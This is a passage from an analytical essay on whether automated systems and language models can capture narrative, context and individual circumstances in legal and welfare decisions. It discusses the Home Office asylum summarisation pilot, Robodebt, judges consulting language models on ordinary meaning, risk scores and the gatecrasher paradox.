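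The researchers measured success with a score that reaches 1 when every true parallel ranks above every false one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82, while two small Llama models scored about 0.35. Probing the small models' internal numbers also gave about 0.35, so there was no sign of knowledge missing from their answers. The failure on this task was therefore specific to the small models, not a general limit of text prediction. Both commercial models date from late 2025, and their developers have released newer ones.

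The skill is somewhat relevant to law, because judges in Hastie and Pennington's pilot study often compared the story before them with a remembered case, which also requires seeing past surface differences. But matching the morals of very short stories is a different task from finding a contradiction between pages 3 and 40 of a transcript. GPT-5.2 would probably notice Mary's cheeseburger, but the proverb test doesn't show whether it would notice conflicting dates in a long interview.

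McGovern and colleagues also tested whether models could find parallel phrases in Augustine's sermons. Probes of the small models scored 0.93, but the models themselves scored less than 0.2 when the researchers asked them. A formula using only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, so the probes may have learned little more than that parallel phrases tend to be close together. High probe scores therefore don't necessarily show that a model has knowledge it can't express. Matched story pairs, like those with Mary, largely rule out the distance shortcut, though they don't remove the confusion between contradiction and surprise.

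Existing tests also cover narrative unevenly. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) lists fifty tasks that make up understanding a narrative, such as identifying a character's motive or the order of events, and compares them with 78 existing benchmarks. It estimates that the benchmarks capture only 27% of the tasks well. Half of the benchmarks had no available data. The usable ones include FlawedFictions, which covers plots, and MotiveBench, which covers motives. There are almost no tests of perspective or of how a narrative reveals information.

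Motives are also awkward to test because most benchmarks accept only one right answer, while reasonable readers may disagree about why a character did something. In legal cases, too, the disputed question is often why somebody acted as she did. A psychologist who writes a contradiction into a story knows that it is a flaw, but a contradiction in testimony could be a lie, a slip of memory or an interpreter's mistake, and whoever notices it still has to work out which.

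### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, has used a language model on testimony of this kind. An asylum applicant tells an official what happened to her and what she fears, and the transcript can run to more than 50 pages. The department's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript for the caseworker who will decide the claim.

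The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it; in the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion in each met the department's standard.

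The finding on quality is weaker than it sounds because technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore can't show what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty summary. The Home Office also doesn't report how those cases would have gone with the removed summaries, which would be the most useful thing to know about a tool with this error rate.

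Caseworkers had mixed opinions of the summaries that passed. In a survey after the first pilot, 77% said the tool helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Only 26 people answered, so 23% is about six caseworkers. Melwani takes the 42% to mean that more than half suspected they had too little information. The evaluation doesn't say whether the others wanted more or less, although complaints about missing references to the transcript suggest he is probably right.

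It is also unclear what "inaccurate" meant. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the campaign group commissioned, notes that the department hasn't explained how it measured accuracy, or whether the model invented facts or merely summarised badly. The difference matters because a caseworker may catch an invented fact by checking the transcript, but has no reason to look for a fact that the summary left out. The opinion stresses that the tool may leave out something crucial because it writes new text instead of indexing the old.

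A summary can get every event right and still leave out evidence. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) explains that narrative theorists distinguish the events of a story in the order they happened, the *fabula*, from the way someone tells them, the *discourse*. A summary tries to keep the fabula but replaces the discourse. In an interview, though, the way an applicant tells her story bears on whether to believe her. A summary can report that "the applicant states that soldiers came to the house" whether she volunteered this in her first answer or agreed to it after the third leading question. If she gives two different dates for an event, the summary may include only one, which would hide a discrepancy that the caseworker ought to ask her about.

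Melwani worries about smaller changes, such as "hid" becoming "stayed" or "enslaved" becoming "imprisoned". He also describes a Somali refugee, AB, who told his story in pieces over several conversations. AB spoke of a stone that someone had smashed into his face and of a windowless room, and smiled in between as if to reassure his listener. Survivors of torture often can't give an orderly account, so a tidy paragraph may misrepresent how they remember. Tidying may also make a survivor easier to believe, by removing a harmless inconsistency that a suspicious official would have held against him.

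Some of this loss happens before the language model receives anything. A transcript doesn't record a smile, and an interpreter has usually already chosen between "hid" and "stayed". A caseworker who reads fifty pages also forgets and condenses. The pilot compared caseworkers with and without a summary, but nobody compared the model's summaries with summaries people wrote from the same transcripts. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the model leaves out more than a tired official would, or leaves out different things.

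The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. The minister, Norris, told Parliament that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before they decide (*Asylum*, 2026). Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. Both statements may be correct, since an official can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. But the summary adds to what caseworkers read, so if they still read every page, the 23 minutes saved must come from reading the transcript faster or less closely. That may do no harm when a caseworker returns to a familiar case, which is one of the uses the Home Office had in mind.

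According to Alsherif and Deen, the tool runs on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Later models' good scores on proverbs are therefore little reassurance to an applicant whose interview the tool processes. The department plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

### Building stories into legal AI

Some researchers think legal AI should be designed to work with stories. In their position paper *Narrative-Based Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Holzenberger, Charlotin and Blair-Stanek (2026) argue that statistical learning is both the main strength of current tools and their main weakness in law, because relying on probabilities conflicts with some of the legal system's needs. They draw on two theories to propose systems that compare narratives instead.

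Conviction Narrative Theory (Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, 2022) is an account of how people choose under radical uncertainty, when they have no reliable probabilities to work with. According to the theory, people construct explanations and make decisions through coherent narratives. Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics that measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Holzenberger and colleagues suggest using it to measure how plausible a narrative is.

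The general idea is that a good explanation makes the whole description short. One adds the length of each story to the length of whatever it leaves unexplained, and prefers the story with the lowest total. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so in practice people estimate the length. A common estimate gives an event of probability *p* a length of −log₂ *p* bits, so an event with a 1 in 2 chance takes one bit and an event with a 1 in 16 chance takes four.

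In a simple version with invented numbers, the welfare official compares two stories about the claimant. "She couldn't be bothered" is short and familiar, and he gives it a prior chance of 1 in 4. The hospital story has more parts, and he gives it 1 in 64. Then three documents arrive, and he thinks each has a 1 in 16 chance of existing if she was careless and a 1 in 2 chance if her account is true.

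| | "Couldn't be bothered" | Hospital story |
|---|---|---|
| The story itself | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| Front-desk diary entry | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Phone company's notice | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Letter from the hospital | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Total | 14 bits | 9 bits |

Before the documents arrive, carelessness is the more plausible explanation because it takes 2 bits, against 6 for the hospital story. Afterwards the hospital story is ahead by 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the same odds from the same guesses if the documents are independent. Measured this way, the plausibility of a narrative is a probability in different units, and narrative and statistical methods differ less sharply than the proposal suggests. Urbaniak had already argued that the two are compatible.

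The proposal could still change what a system assigns probabilities to. A system of the kind that Holzenberger and colleagues want would compare explanations of this claimant's absences, which is much closer than a risk score to what the penalty rule requires. The difficulty is where the 1 in 64 comes from. If a language model supplies it, the plausibility of her story depends on what people have written about claimants like her, and prejudice in the training text would give the true explanation a longer description and so a lower probability. Holzenberger and colleagues describe their experiments with language models as preliminary.

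An older approach relies less on such numbers. In 2011, Floris Bex proposed a theory of evidence that *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025) describes as a hybrid, based on argumentation and explanation. Stories explain the evidence. For example, a story in which the claimant was at the hospital with a dead phone explains the three absences and the code "no contact". Arguments go in the other direction, from a piece of evidence to an event in the story. For example, the receptionist says that the claimant spoke to her, and people usually remember such conversations, so the conversation probably took place.

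Each argument relies on a generalisation, which an opponent can attack, for example by arguing that the receptionist may see eighty people a day and remember few of them. After such attacks, some events in a story still have support, while others have lost it or never had any. The fact-finder then compares the rival stories on what they explain and how well the evidence supports them. "She couldn't be bothered" is a short story, but it does badly in this comparison because no evidence in the file supports the motive.

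The method could also improve asylum summaries. A language model could draft the account and link each event to the interview lines that support it and any that conflict with it. The caseworker could then check the links without having to settle whether the model had understood the applicant. The designers of the Home Office's pilot left out references to the transcript to keep the tool technically simple.

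## Circumstances that no rule or data field anticipated

A summarising tool can work only with what an applicant said in the interview, and many circumstances that matter to a case never reach a file. Premise 2 is that a right decision needs this context and that nobody can list it in advance.

A welfare office could list the usual reasons for missing an appointment, such as illness, a bereavement or a cancelled bus, but whether one circumstance matters depends on others. The invented claimant's dead phone matters because the office tried to ring her. If the office had written instead, and she had read the letter, the phone would make no difference. A full list would therefore have to include the conditions under which each item counts, and those conditions are further circumstances.

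### Rules that end in "unless"

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that general words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, which he called open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that people who make rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they miss. Councillors who wanted a quiet park may never have thought about a child's electric car, and so never weighed the quiet against the child's fun. Defining "vehicle" more sharply wouldn't reveal what they would have chosen.

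An ambulance is certainly a vehicle, but few people think the rule should keep it away from someone having a heart attack by the pond. In a 1949 essay, Hart borrowed the word "defeasible" from property law to describe legal concepts that apply unless something defeats them. For example, an agreement makes a binding contract unless one side lied to or threatened the other. He later argued that a rule ending in "unless" is still a rule, even if nobody can list every exception. Breaking a promise to visit a friend because another person is dangerously ill doesn't show that promises never bind.

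Unlike ordinary deduction, defeasible reasoning allows new premises to undermine a conclusion that followed from the earlier ones. For example, a claimant's three missed appointments support a penalty. News that her father was dying removes that support, and evidence that she was actually on holiday would restore it.

Adding an exception to a rule deals with the case that prompted it, but the exception is also written in general words, and cases will later arise that nobody had in mind. Suppose the council adds "except ambulances" to its ban on vehicles in the park, and an ambulance driver starts cutting through the park to get lunch. The council narrows the exception to "ambulances answering an emergency". Then a neighbour drives a man with chest pains through the park in her own car because no ambulance is free. The council could make an exception for her too, but it won't always be clear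 what counts as an emergency, and the new exception will need exceptions.

Lawmakers can instead use a catch-all, such as the "good reason" in the invented claimant's case. It can cover any circumstance, foreseen or not, but only because someone decides each time what counts. To put it into code, programmers must either list the good reasons, which again leaves out any that nobody foresaw, or add a field where a person records her decision.

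Lists are still useful. Most vehicles that people drive into parks are cars, and a rule with thirty exceptions might give the right result in all but a few cases in a thousand. The number of cases that fall outside a list has to be measured, and it is probably very different for parking fines and for asylum claims.

### How systems lose circumstances that people foresaw

A system can also miss a circumstance that everybody expected. The simplest reason is that the form has no field for it. The claimant's office may, for example, have a code for "no contact" but none for "spoke to the front desk".

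Programmers alter the law when they turn it into code. When a statute depends on a fact that the office applying it doesn't hold, they substitute the closest available data. The substitute may be right for most people but badly wrong for some.

The circumstance may also stay hidden because nobody asks about it. The claimant doesn't know that the receptionist keeps a diary, and she may not know that a dying parent counts as a good reason. If the letter's only question is whether she missed the appointments, her honest answer is yes.

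All of these happened in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts as if people earned their yearly income evenly.

### A year's income divided by 26

Australia's Social Security Act 1991 bases benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that people get help while they are out of work. But the welfare department checked claims against tax records from employers, who could report a worker's pay for the whole financial year without saying when she had worked. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length from the Royal Commission's overview, which explains the method. If the recipient didn't explain a difference between the records, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had reported.

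Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then lost her job. From January to June she earned nothing and claimed a benefit. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100, although these are not the real Australian rates. She correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights, so the department paid her A$6,500.

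Her employer reported the whole financial year as the period of work. The tax office therefore had A$26,000 for the year, while the welfare department had a declared income of zero. The software flagged the difference, then spread the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights.

| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
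| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The averaged income is A$900 above the allowance, so it cuts the benefit by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the debt to A$6,435. She would have to repay almost all of the A$6,500, although she had been entitled to all of it.

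For a yearly income *Y*, the false debt before the penalty is 13 × ½ × (*Y*/26 − 100), so it grows with what she earned before she needed help. At an income of A$28,600, the debt would equal her entire benefit. If the employer had reported the correct dates, the software would have spread her pay over the 13 fortnights she worked, and she would have owed nothing.

Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, explains this in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation.

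The department let people correct the figures, but its process was unlikely to reveal the relevant fact. Its letters left out the compliance division's telephone number because staff wanted recipients to respond online. The website asked them to confirm the employer's name and the total for the period, but didn't warn them that the department would average the total. The woman in the example would probably have confirmed the A$26,000, since she had earned it that year. Some letters went to old addresses. People who understood the problem might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

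### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that averaging didn't follow the Act's required method for calculating income and often gave inaccurate results, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's later investigation of six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

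Australia's Robodebt scheme started from 866,857 possible overpayments, although a difference between two records didn't show that anyone had been overpaid. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. In total, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

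The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Lawsuits over the scheme have cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

Some of the people the department pursued may have owed money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) has a category for people whose recalculated debts, not based only on averaging, equalled or exceeded what the government had recovered. Averaging could therefore produce a figure that was too low as well as one that was far too high. In both cases, the department's legal fault was claiming a debt without evidence of when the person earned the money.

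Robodebt is a poor example of a circumstance that nobody could have listed, though critics of automated decisions often use it to show that software can't deal with context. It does show that a calculation can go badly wrong when it leaves out a relevant circumstance, but that circumstance was irregular income, which was the reason the Act referred to fortnights at all. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation. The next year's Cabinet submission didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled officers of another department while they were preparing the submission, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

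A coded rule would have handled the woman's case correctly if it had been given the right data. Someone needed to find out which months she had worked, but the scheme's savings depended on having fewer staff to do that.

Some recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address the ways the scheme lost information. The Commission recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who could then compare the code with the statute. Anyone who compared the division by 26 with the wording of the Act would have had a good chance of noticing the problem. The Commission also recommended that staff record on a person's file any circumstances that affect her ability to respond to checks. This would help, but it adds another data field, and someone would still have to ask her what to record in it.

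### What a system that reads can use

Suppose the woman's file also contained an old letter in which she mentioned that her contract had ended at Christmas. A coded rule cannot use that sentence, because no field corresponds to it. A language model could connect it with the yearly total and flag that she earned nothing in the months when she claimed, even if nobody had foreseen that a letter about something else might contain contract dates. In circumstances like this, language models weaken the claim that automated systems lack context.

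A draft that takes account of the letter is better than one that doesn't, and a reviewer can see which she has been given. McBride may still be right to object that such text doesn't come from legal reasoning.

A more serious limit is that a language model can't use a letter nobody wrote. Many Robodebt files contained an income total, a period and no reply, and a model couldn't tell from such a file when the woman had worked either. It might flag the missing dates and draft a question to her. That would be useful, though the department could have put the same question in its standard letter in 2015. A circumstance may also be recorded in the file but left out of a summary, as can happen with asylum interviews.

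A system that reads everything must also ignore what doesn't matter. Harvard Law School describes experiments by Carissa Chen, who put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. The answers were inconsistent over time, and irrelevant remarks could change them. Telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. A claimant's letter is full of irrelevant remarks, such as comments about the weather, and they shouldn't affect the decision. Chen thinks a person would give the same answer about the tomato six months later. That is plausible, but people may also be inconsistent in the doubtful cases that reach the courts.

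### Asking a model what a word means

Some judges have used language models for the other part of Hart's problem, deciding whether a word covers a doubtful case. In 2024, an American appeal court had to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom looked in dictionaries, found no clear test, and asked ChatGPT. In a separate opinion, he suggested that judges might consider language models as one tool among several, because the models are trained on so much everyday writing.

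Newsom is a textualist, meaning he reads a law according to what its words ordinarily meant when lawmakers adopted it. He consulted models again in the case of Deleon, who had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery. The law allowed a longer sentence if a robber had "physically restrained" someone. Newsom repeatedly asked three models what the phrase ordinarily means, and their answers consistently defined it as requiring tangible force. This matched the dictionaries and his own intuition, and he concluded that the longer sentence shouldn't have applied.

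Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that this practice can't provide the objectivity its supporters want. The meaning of words depends on context, so a judge has to decide which context to consider, and that choice often determines the result. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), textualists on the US Supreme Court disagreed about whether a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of … sex" protects gay and transgender employees. Part of the dispute was whether to consider what most people thought about homosexuality in 1964. Neither a survey nor a language model could have settled that. If every judge used the same model and the same question, the answers might be more consistent, but whoever wrote the question and built the model would then be making the choices.

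This is a good argument against calling the result objective. It is a weaker argument against using models at all, because judges also choose between dictionaries, and Pruss and Allen accept that judges will treat models as one more flawed source of evidence.

Pruss and Allen also argue that nobody can check whether a model has found the ordinary meaning. Textualists often define it as what words convey to *reasonable* people, and a researcher can't survey an imaginary reasonable person. Engel and McAdams tried to solve this with an earlier survey that asked 2,800 English speakers which things count as vehicles. They tested different questions until GPT's estimates came close to the survey's results. Pruss and Allen reply that Engel and McAdams picked the correct answers first and then adjusted the question to reproduce them. The evidence would be fairer if the same wording also worked on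 terms that weren't used to choose it. Even then, matching what people say would not be enough to show what words convey to reasonable people.

Other researchers measure how similar two words are by comparing the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent them inside a model. They use the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. By this measure, "bicycle" might be closer to "vehicle" than "stroller" is. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who ran the vehicle survey, objects that context, not similarity, determines what a word means in a rule.

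Pruss and Allen's last argument would apply even to a model that predicted public opinion perfectly. A judge has a duty to decide the case, and she doesn't fulfil it by handing the question to a poll or to a machine that imitates one. Tossing a coin would remove her personal bias just as well. Newsom partly agrees. He said at the Harvard event that judges shouldn't ask ChatGPT to answer the question before them, and he points out that he asked only what the words mean. But the distinction makes little difference in Deleon's case, because he only pointed a gun, and if "physically restrained" requires tangible force, there isn't much left to decide.

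Evidence about ordinary meaning can help when it is unclear whether a word applies, but not when the word clearly applies and the rule ought to give way. Asked whether the ambulance in Hart's example is a vehicle, people and models would presumably both answer yes, and they would be right. That answer doesn't help anyone decide whether the driver broke the rule by saving a life.

### When rules leave context out on purpose

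Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that rules are meant to leave circumstances out, so a missing circumstance is not necessarily a defect. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy the customers. The ban excludes some dogs that wouldn't annoy anyone and admits some children who do. But if the manager may admit any dog that seems harmless to her, she is deciding by the rule's purpose, and the rule itself doesn't affect her decision. On Schauer's view, a rule matters only if people follow it even when it serves its purpose badly.

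One reason to want strict rules is that people can predict how they will apply. A customer can know before she leaves home that her dog can't come in. Another reason is that people make mistakes when they judge exceptions. Suppose a strict rule gives the wrong result in 50 unusual cases out of 1,000. Officials who can make exceptions correct 40 of those but also accept bad excuses in 60 of the other 950. The strict rule makes 50 errors and the officials make 70. If the officials accepted only 20 bad excuses, they would make 30 errors, fewer than the strict rule. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would depend on how well the officials judge and how much time they have.

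Equal treatment is a more awkward reason for applying a rule strictly, because a strict rule also treats unlike cases alike. It gives the claimant whose father was dying the same penalty as someone who overslept. Schauer recognised this, and argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that equality sometimes requires people to ignore real differences. For example, each citizen gets one vote regardless of how much she knows about politics. Ignoring differences is much harder to justify when the rule penalises people for missing appointments.

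Schauer also denied that rules are defeasible by nature. A legal system can require officials to apply a rule even in cases that nobody foresaw, and many systems come close to this with filing deadlines. It can instead let courts relieve people of a rule's harsh results, as they do under equity. This part of Schauer's argument seems persuasive, and if he is right, premise 2 can't hold for every decision. How much context a decision needs depends partly on how much the lawmakers chose to allow. The invented claimant's rule contains the words "good reason", so an official who ignores the hospital is applying the rule wrongly.

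This argument doesn't support Robodebt. Parliament had chosen a rule based on actual fortnightly income, and the department replaced it with one that was easier to calculate. Recipients also didn't get the predictability that strict rules are supposed to provide. They couldn't have foreseen a debt based on income they hadn't earned in those fortnights, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

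Human judgement also compares less well with the automated system than premise 2 suggests. In 2015, before the online system began, the department ran a manual version in which staff also relied on the tax data to raise debts when recipients didn't reply. In reviews before Robodebt, officers could find out when someone had worked because they contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the difference, required the employer to give more specific pay information. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, whereas the online system sent out 20,000 notices a week after September 2016.

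## Judging a person and judging a class of people

Robodebt's averages at least came from the recipient's own income, whereas a risk score depends on what other people did. Risk scores are therefore the main target of premise 3, which is that a right decision must judge the person and not the class of people who resemble her.

### How a risk score is made

Developers start with old records, such as a database showing which released prisoners the police arrested again. They look for facts associated with rearrest and combine them into a score. Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s, did this by hand, scoring 21 facts about each prisoner as 0 or 1 and adding them up. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19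 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Newer tools give some facts more weight than others. A common method, logistic regression, adds the weighted facts to get a total *z* and converts it into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The conversion is necessary because a total can be any number, but a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 50%, and lower totals give lower probabilities. A program chooses the weights that best fit the formula to the old records.

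Here is the calculation for a man of 23 with three convictions and a job, using invented weights:

| Fact | Weight | His entry | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −2.0 |
| Earlier convictions | +0.3 each | 3 | +0.9 |
| Under 25 | +0.7 | yes | +0.7 |
| Has a job | −0.2 | yes | −0.2 |
| Total | | | −0.6 |

The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. If he lost his job, the total would be −0.4 and his risk would rise to 40%.

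If the formula is accurate and a court releases a hundred people with these same entries, the police will rearrest about 35 of them. The score doesn't show which 35, or whether rearrest is uncertain for all hundred or 35 are already planning a burglary and the other 65 have given up crime. The psychologist Gordon Allport thought in 1942 that each offender was certain either to reoffend or not to. He wrote, in a passage Recht quotes, that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial".

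The number also depends on which questions the form asks. If the developers had never asked about jobs, the formula would group this man with unemployed men of his age and record, and his score would probably be a little higher, even though nothing about him would have changed. Jorgensen writes in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that a score measures how often something happened among people in the database who are similar to him on the chosen variables.

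### Where the demand for individual judgement comes from

American death penalty law contains the strongest statements of the demand that courts judge people as individuals. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. The leading opinion objected that the law treated people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

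In 1978, in *Lockett v. Ohio*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that let judges weigh only a short list of reasons for mercy. Sandra Lockett had waited in the getaway car during a robbery in which an accomplice killed a pawnbroker. Four justices concluded that, in almost every capital case, the sentencer must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character, record or crime that she offers as a reason to spare her life. A majority later applied this rule in *Eddings v. Oklahoma*, where a state court had said that the defendant's family history helped to explain a killing but didn't excuse it.

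These decisions support premise 3 less than they seem to. The law in *Woodson* based the sentence on the conviction alone, and a risk score uses more information than that. *Lockett* is a bigger problem for scores. No form can have a field for "any" circumstance, so a score could never be the only basis for a death sentence. But a judge who looks at a score and then hears everything the defendant offers has done what *Lockett* requires. Both decisions also concern only the death penalty.

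The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) dealt with the use of a risk score in an ordinary sentencing. The trial judge had a COMPAS report that rated Loomis high risk for reoffending before trial, reoffending generally and reoffending violently. Loomis argued that the judge had sentenced him as part of a group, using a commercial formula he couldn't examine. In a passage reproduced in *Fairness*, an online casebook chapter, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that COMPAS compares an individual with a similar group and doesn't predict his specific likelihood of reoffending.

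The court upheld the sentence anyway. According to *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, the court ruled unanimously that judges may consider the scores if they observe certain limits. The trial judge had explained that other, independent factors supported the score, so the score hadn't determined the result.

This compromise is hard to apply. If the other factors justified the sentence, the score was unnecessary, and if they didn't, Loomis's punishment depended partly on what other people had done. The score may also overlap with those factors. Route Fifty's *We use big data to sentence criminals* (2017) points out that risk tools tend to weight criminal history heavily. A judge who reads the defendant's record and then his score may therefore count the same convictions twice.

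In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces the idea to Aristotle and mentions that a human in the loop might examine information the algorithm doesn't consider, or reason about mitigating circumstances in ways it couldn't.

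Binns also warns that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that some people may get more of it than others. For example, if officials in an office look only at appeals, individual justice goes mainly to people who know how to appeal.

### The gatecrasher

People also resist group statistics as proof of what somebody has already done. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether spectator A paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%. A civil court normally finds for whichever side is more likely to be right, so it seems the organisers should win a case against him.

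Cohen thought this was manifestly unjust. The organisers could also sue the other 999 spectators on the same evidence. If admission cost $10, they would collect $10,000 for a loss of $5,010, and the remaining $4,990 would come from people who had already paid.

But the court would make slightly fewer mistakes by ruling for the organisers. It would make 499 if it found everyone liable and 501 if it found nobody liable. It could instead charge each spectator $5.01, which would recover exactly what the organisers lost, but the 499 people who had already paid would pay again and the 501 who hadn't would get in for about half price.

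The reluctance persists when the numbers are less close. *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* describes a football match with 1,000 spectators and only 100 tickets sold, where it still seems wrong to hold one spectator liable on that evidence alone. Psychologists have also found this reluctance in experiments and, as Ross notes, call it the Wells effect.

Ordinary evidence also relies on statistics, which is a problem for the common explanation that the count proves nothing about A in particular. *The Case for Sensitivity* compares two ways of proving that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Testimony that the bus was blue is enough if the eyewitness is right 70% of the time, but showing that the company owns 70% of the buses is not. Yet the reason to believe the eyewitness is that 70% of identifications like hers are correct, which is also a fact about a class.

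Sensitivity does distinguish the witness's testimony from the company's share of the buses. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but the company would still own 70% of the buses. It is less clear why a court that wants to make as few mistakes as possible should care about sensitivity. One answer is that spectators have no reason to pay if they know they will lose in court whether or not they do.

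Other explanations appeal to belief. A Massachusetts judge whom Cohen quotes held in 1940 that a fact is proved only when the court actually believes it. On this view, coloured cars may outnumber black ones, but that wouldn't justify a finding that an unknown car was coloured. But the experiments on jurors suggest that a well-ordered story can make them believe it whether or not it is true, so it seems odd to prefer belief to a reliable number. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, rejects the explanations based on belief and knowledge and argues that statistics can be enough.

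Cohen blamed the puzzle on the assumption that the two sides' probabilities must add up to one, which means any weakness in A's case strengthens the organisers'. He wanted courts to measure the strength of each case separately, so that both could be weak. This solves the puzzle, but it requires giving up ordinary probability as the measure of legal proof.

*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects to the example instead, because real lawsuits begin with a claim that somebody did a specific thing, and the rodeo count doesn't describe anything that A did. The criticism is fair, but the organisers' lawyer could allege that A climbed the fence, and the court would then face the same 50.1% figure.

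Urbaniak requires a story of guilt to be resilient against further evidence. Jorgensen sets a similar condition for any belief that people use to justify harming someone. This seems the most useful explanation for a welfare office or a court.

The case against A fails this test. Suppose a friend testifies that he saw A at the pay booth, and such testimony is twice as likely if A paid as if A didn't. The odds that A didn't pay fall from 501:499 to 501:998, a probability of about 33%, so one ordinary witness reverses the result. Cohen's example rules out any such witness, which weakens the explanation for that example, but real cases seldom rule one out.

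The same reasoning applies to the invented welfare claimant. Even if 80% of people with the code "no contact" had no good reason for their absence, an official shouldn't conclude that she had none, because a call to the hospital could show otherwise.

Predictions are different, because nobody can witness what a defendant will do next year. A judge deciding on bail must rely on patterns in past behaviour, with or without a formula. The gatecrasher case is therefore a better argument against using statistics to establish what someone did than against using them to predict what he will do.

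### The broken leg

Even for predictions, one unusual fact can defeat a good formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared statistical predictions with experts' judgements in a 1954 book, gave the example of a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that should reduce the probability of his going to nearly zero. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives a similar reason for letting people override an algorithm: errors in the data or unusual facts can make it unreliable.

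As Recht explains, Meehl accepted that experts may notice such things, but he wanted someone to count how often they were right when they claimed a case was different. Recht cites a review of 136 comparisons between experts and formulas. Formulas did clearly better in 46% of them, the two did about equally well in 48%, and experts did clearly better in fewer than 6%.

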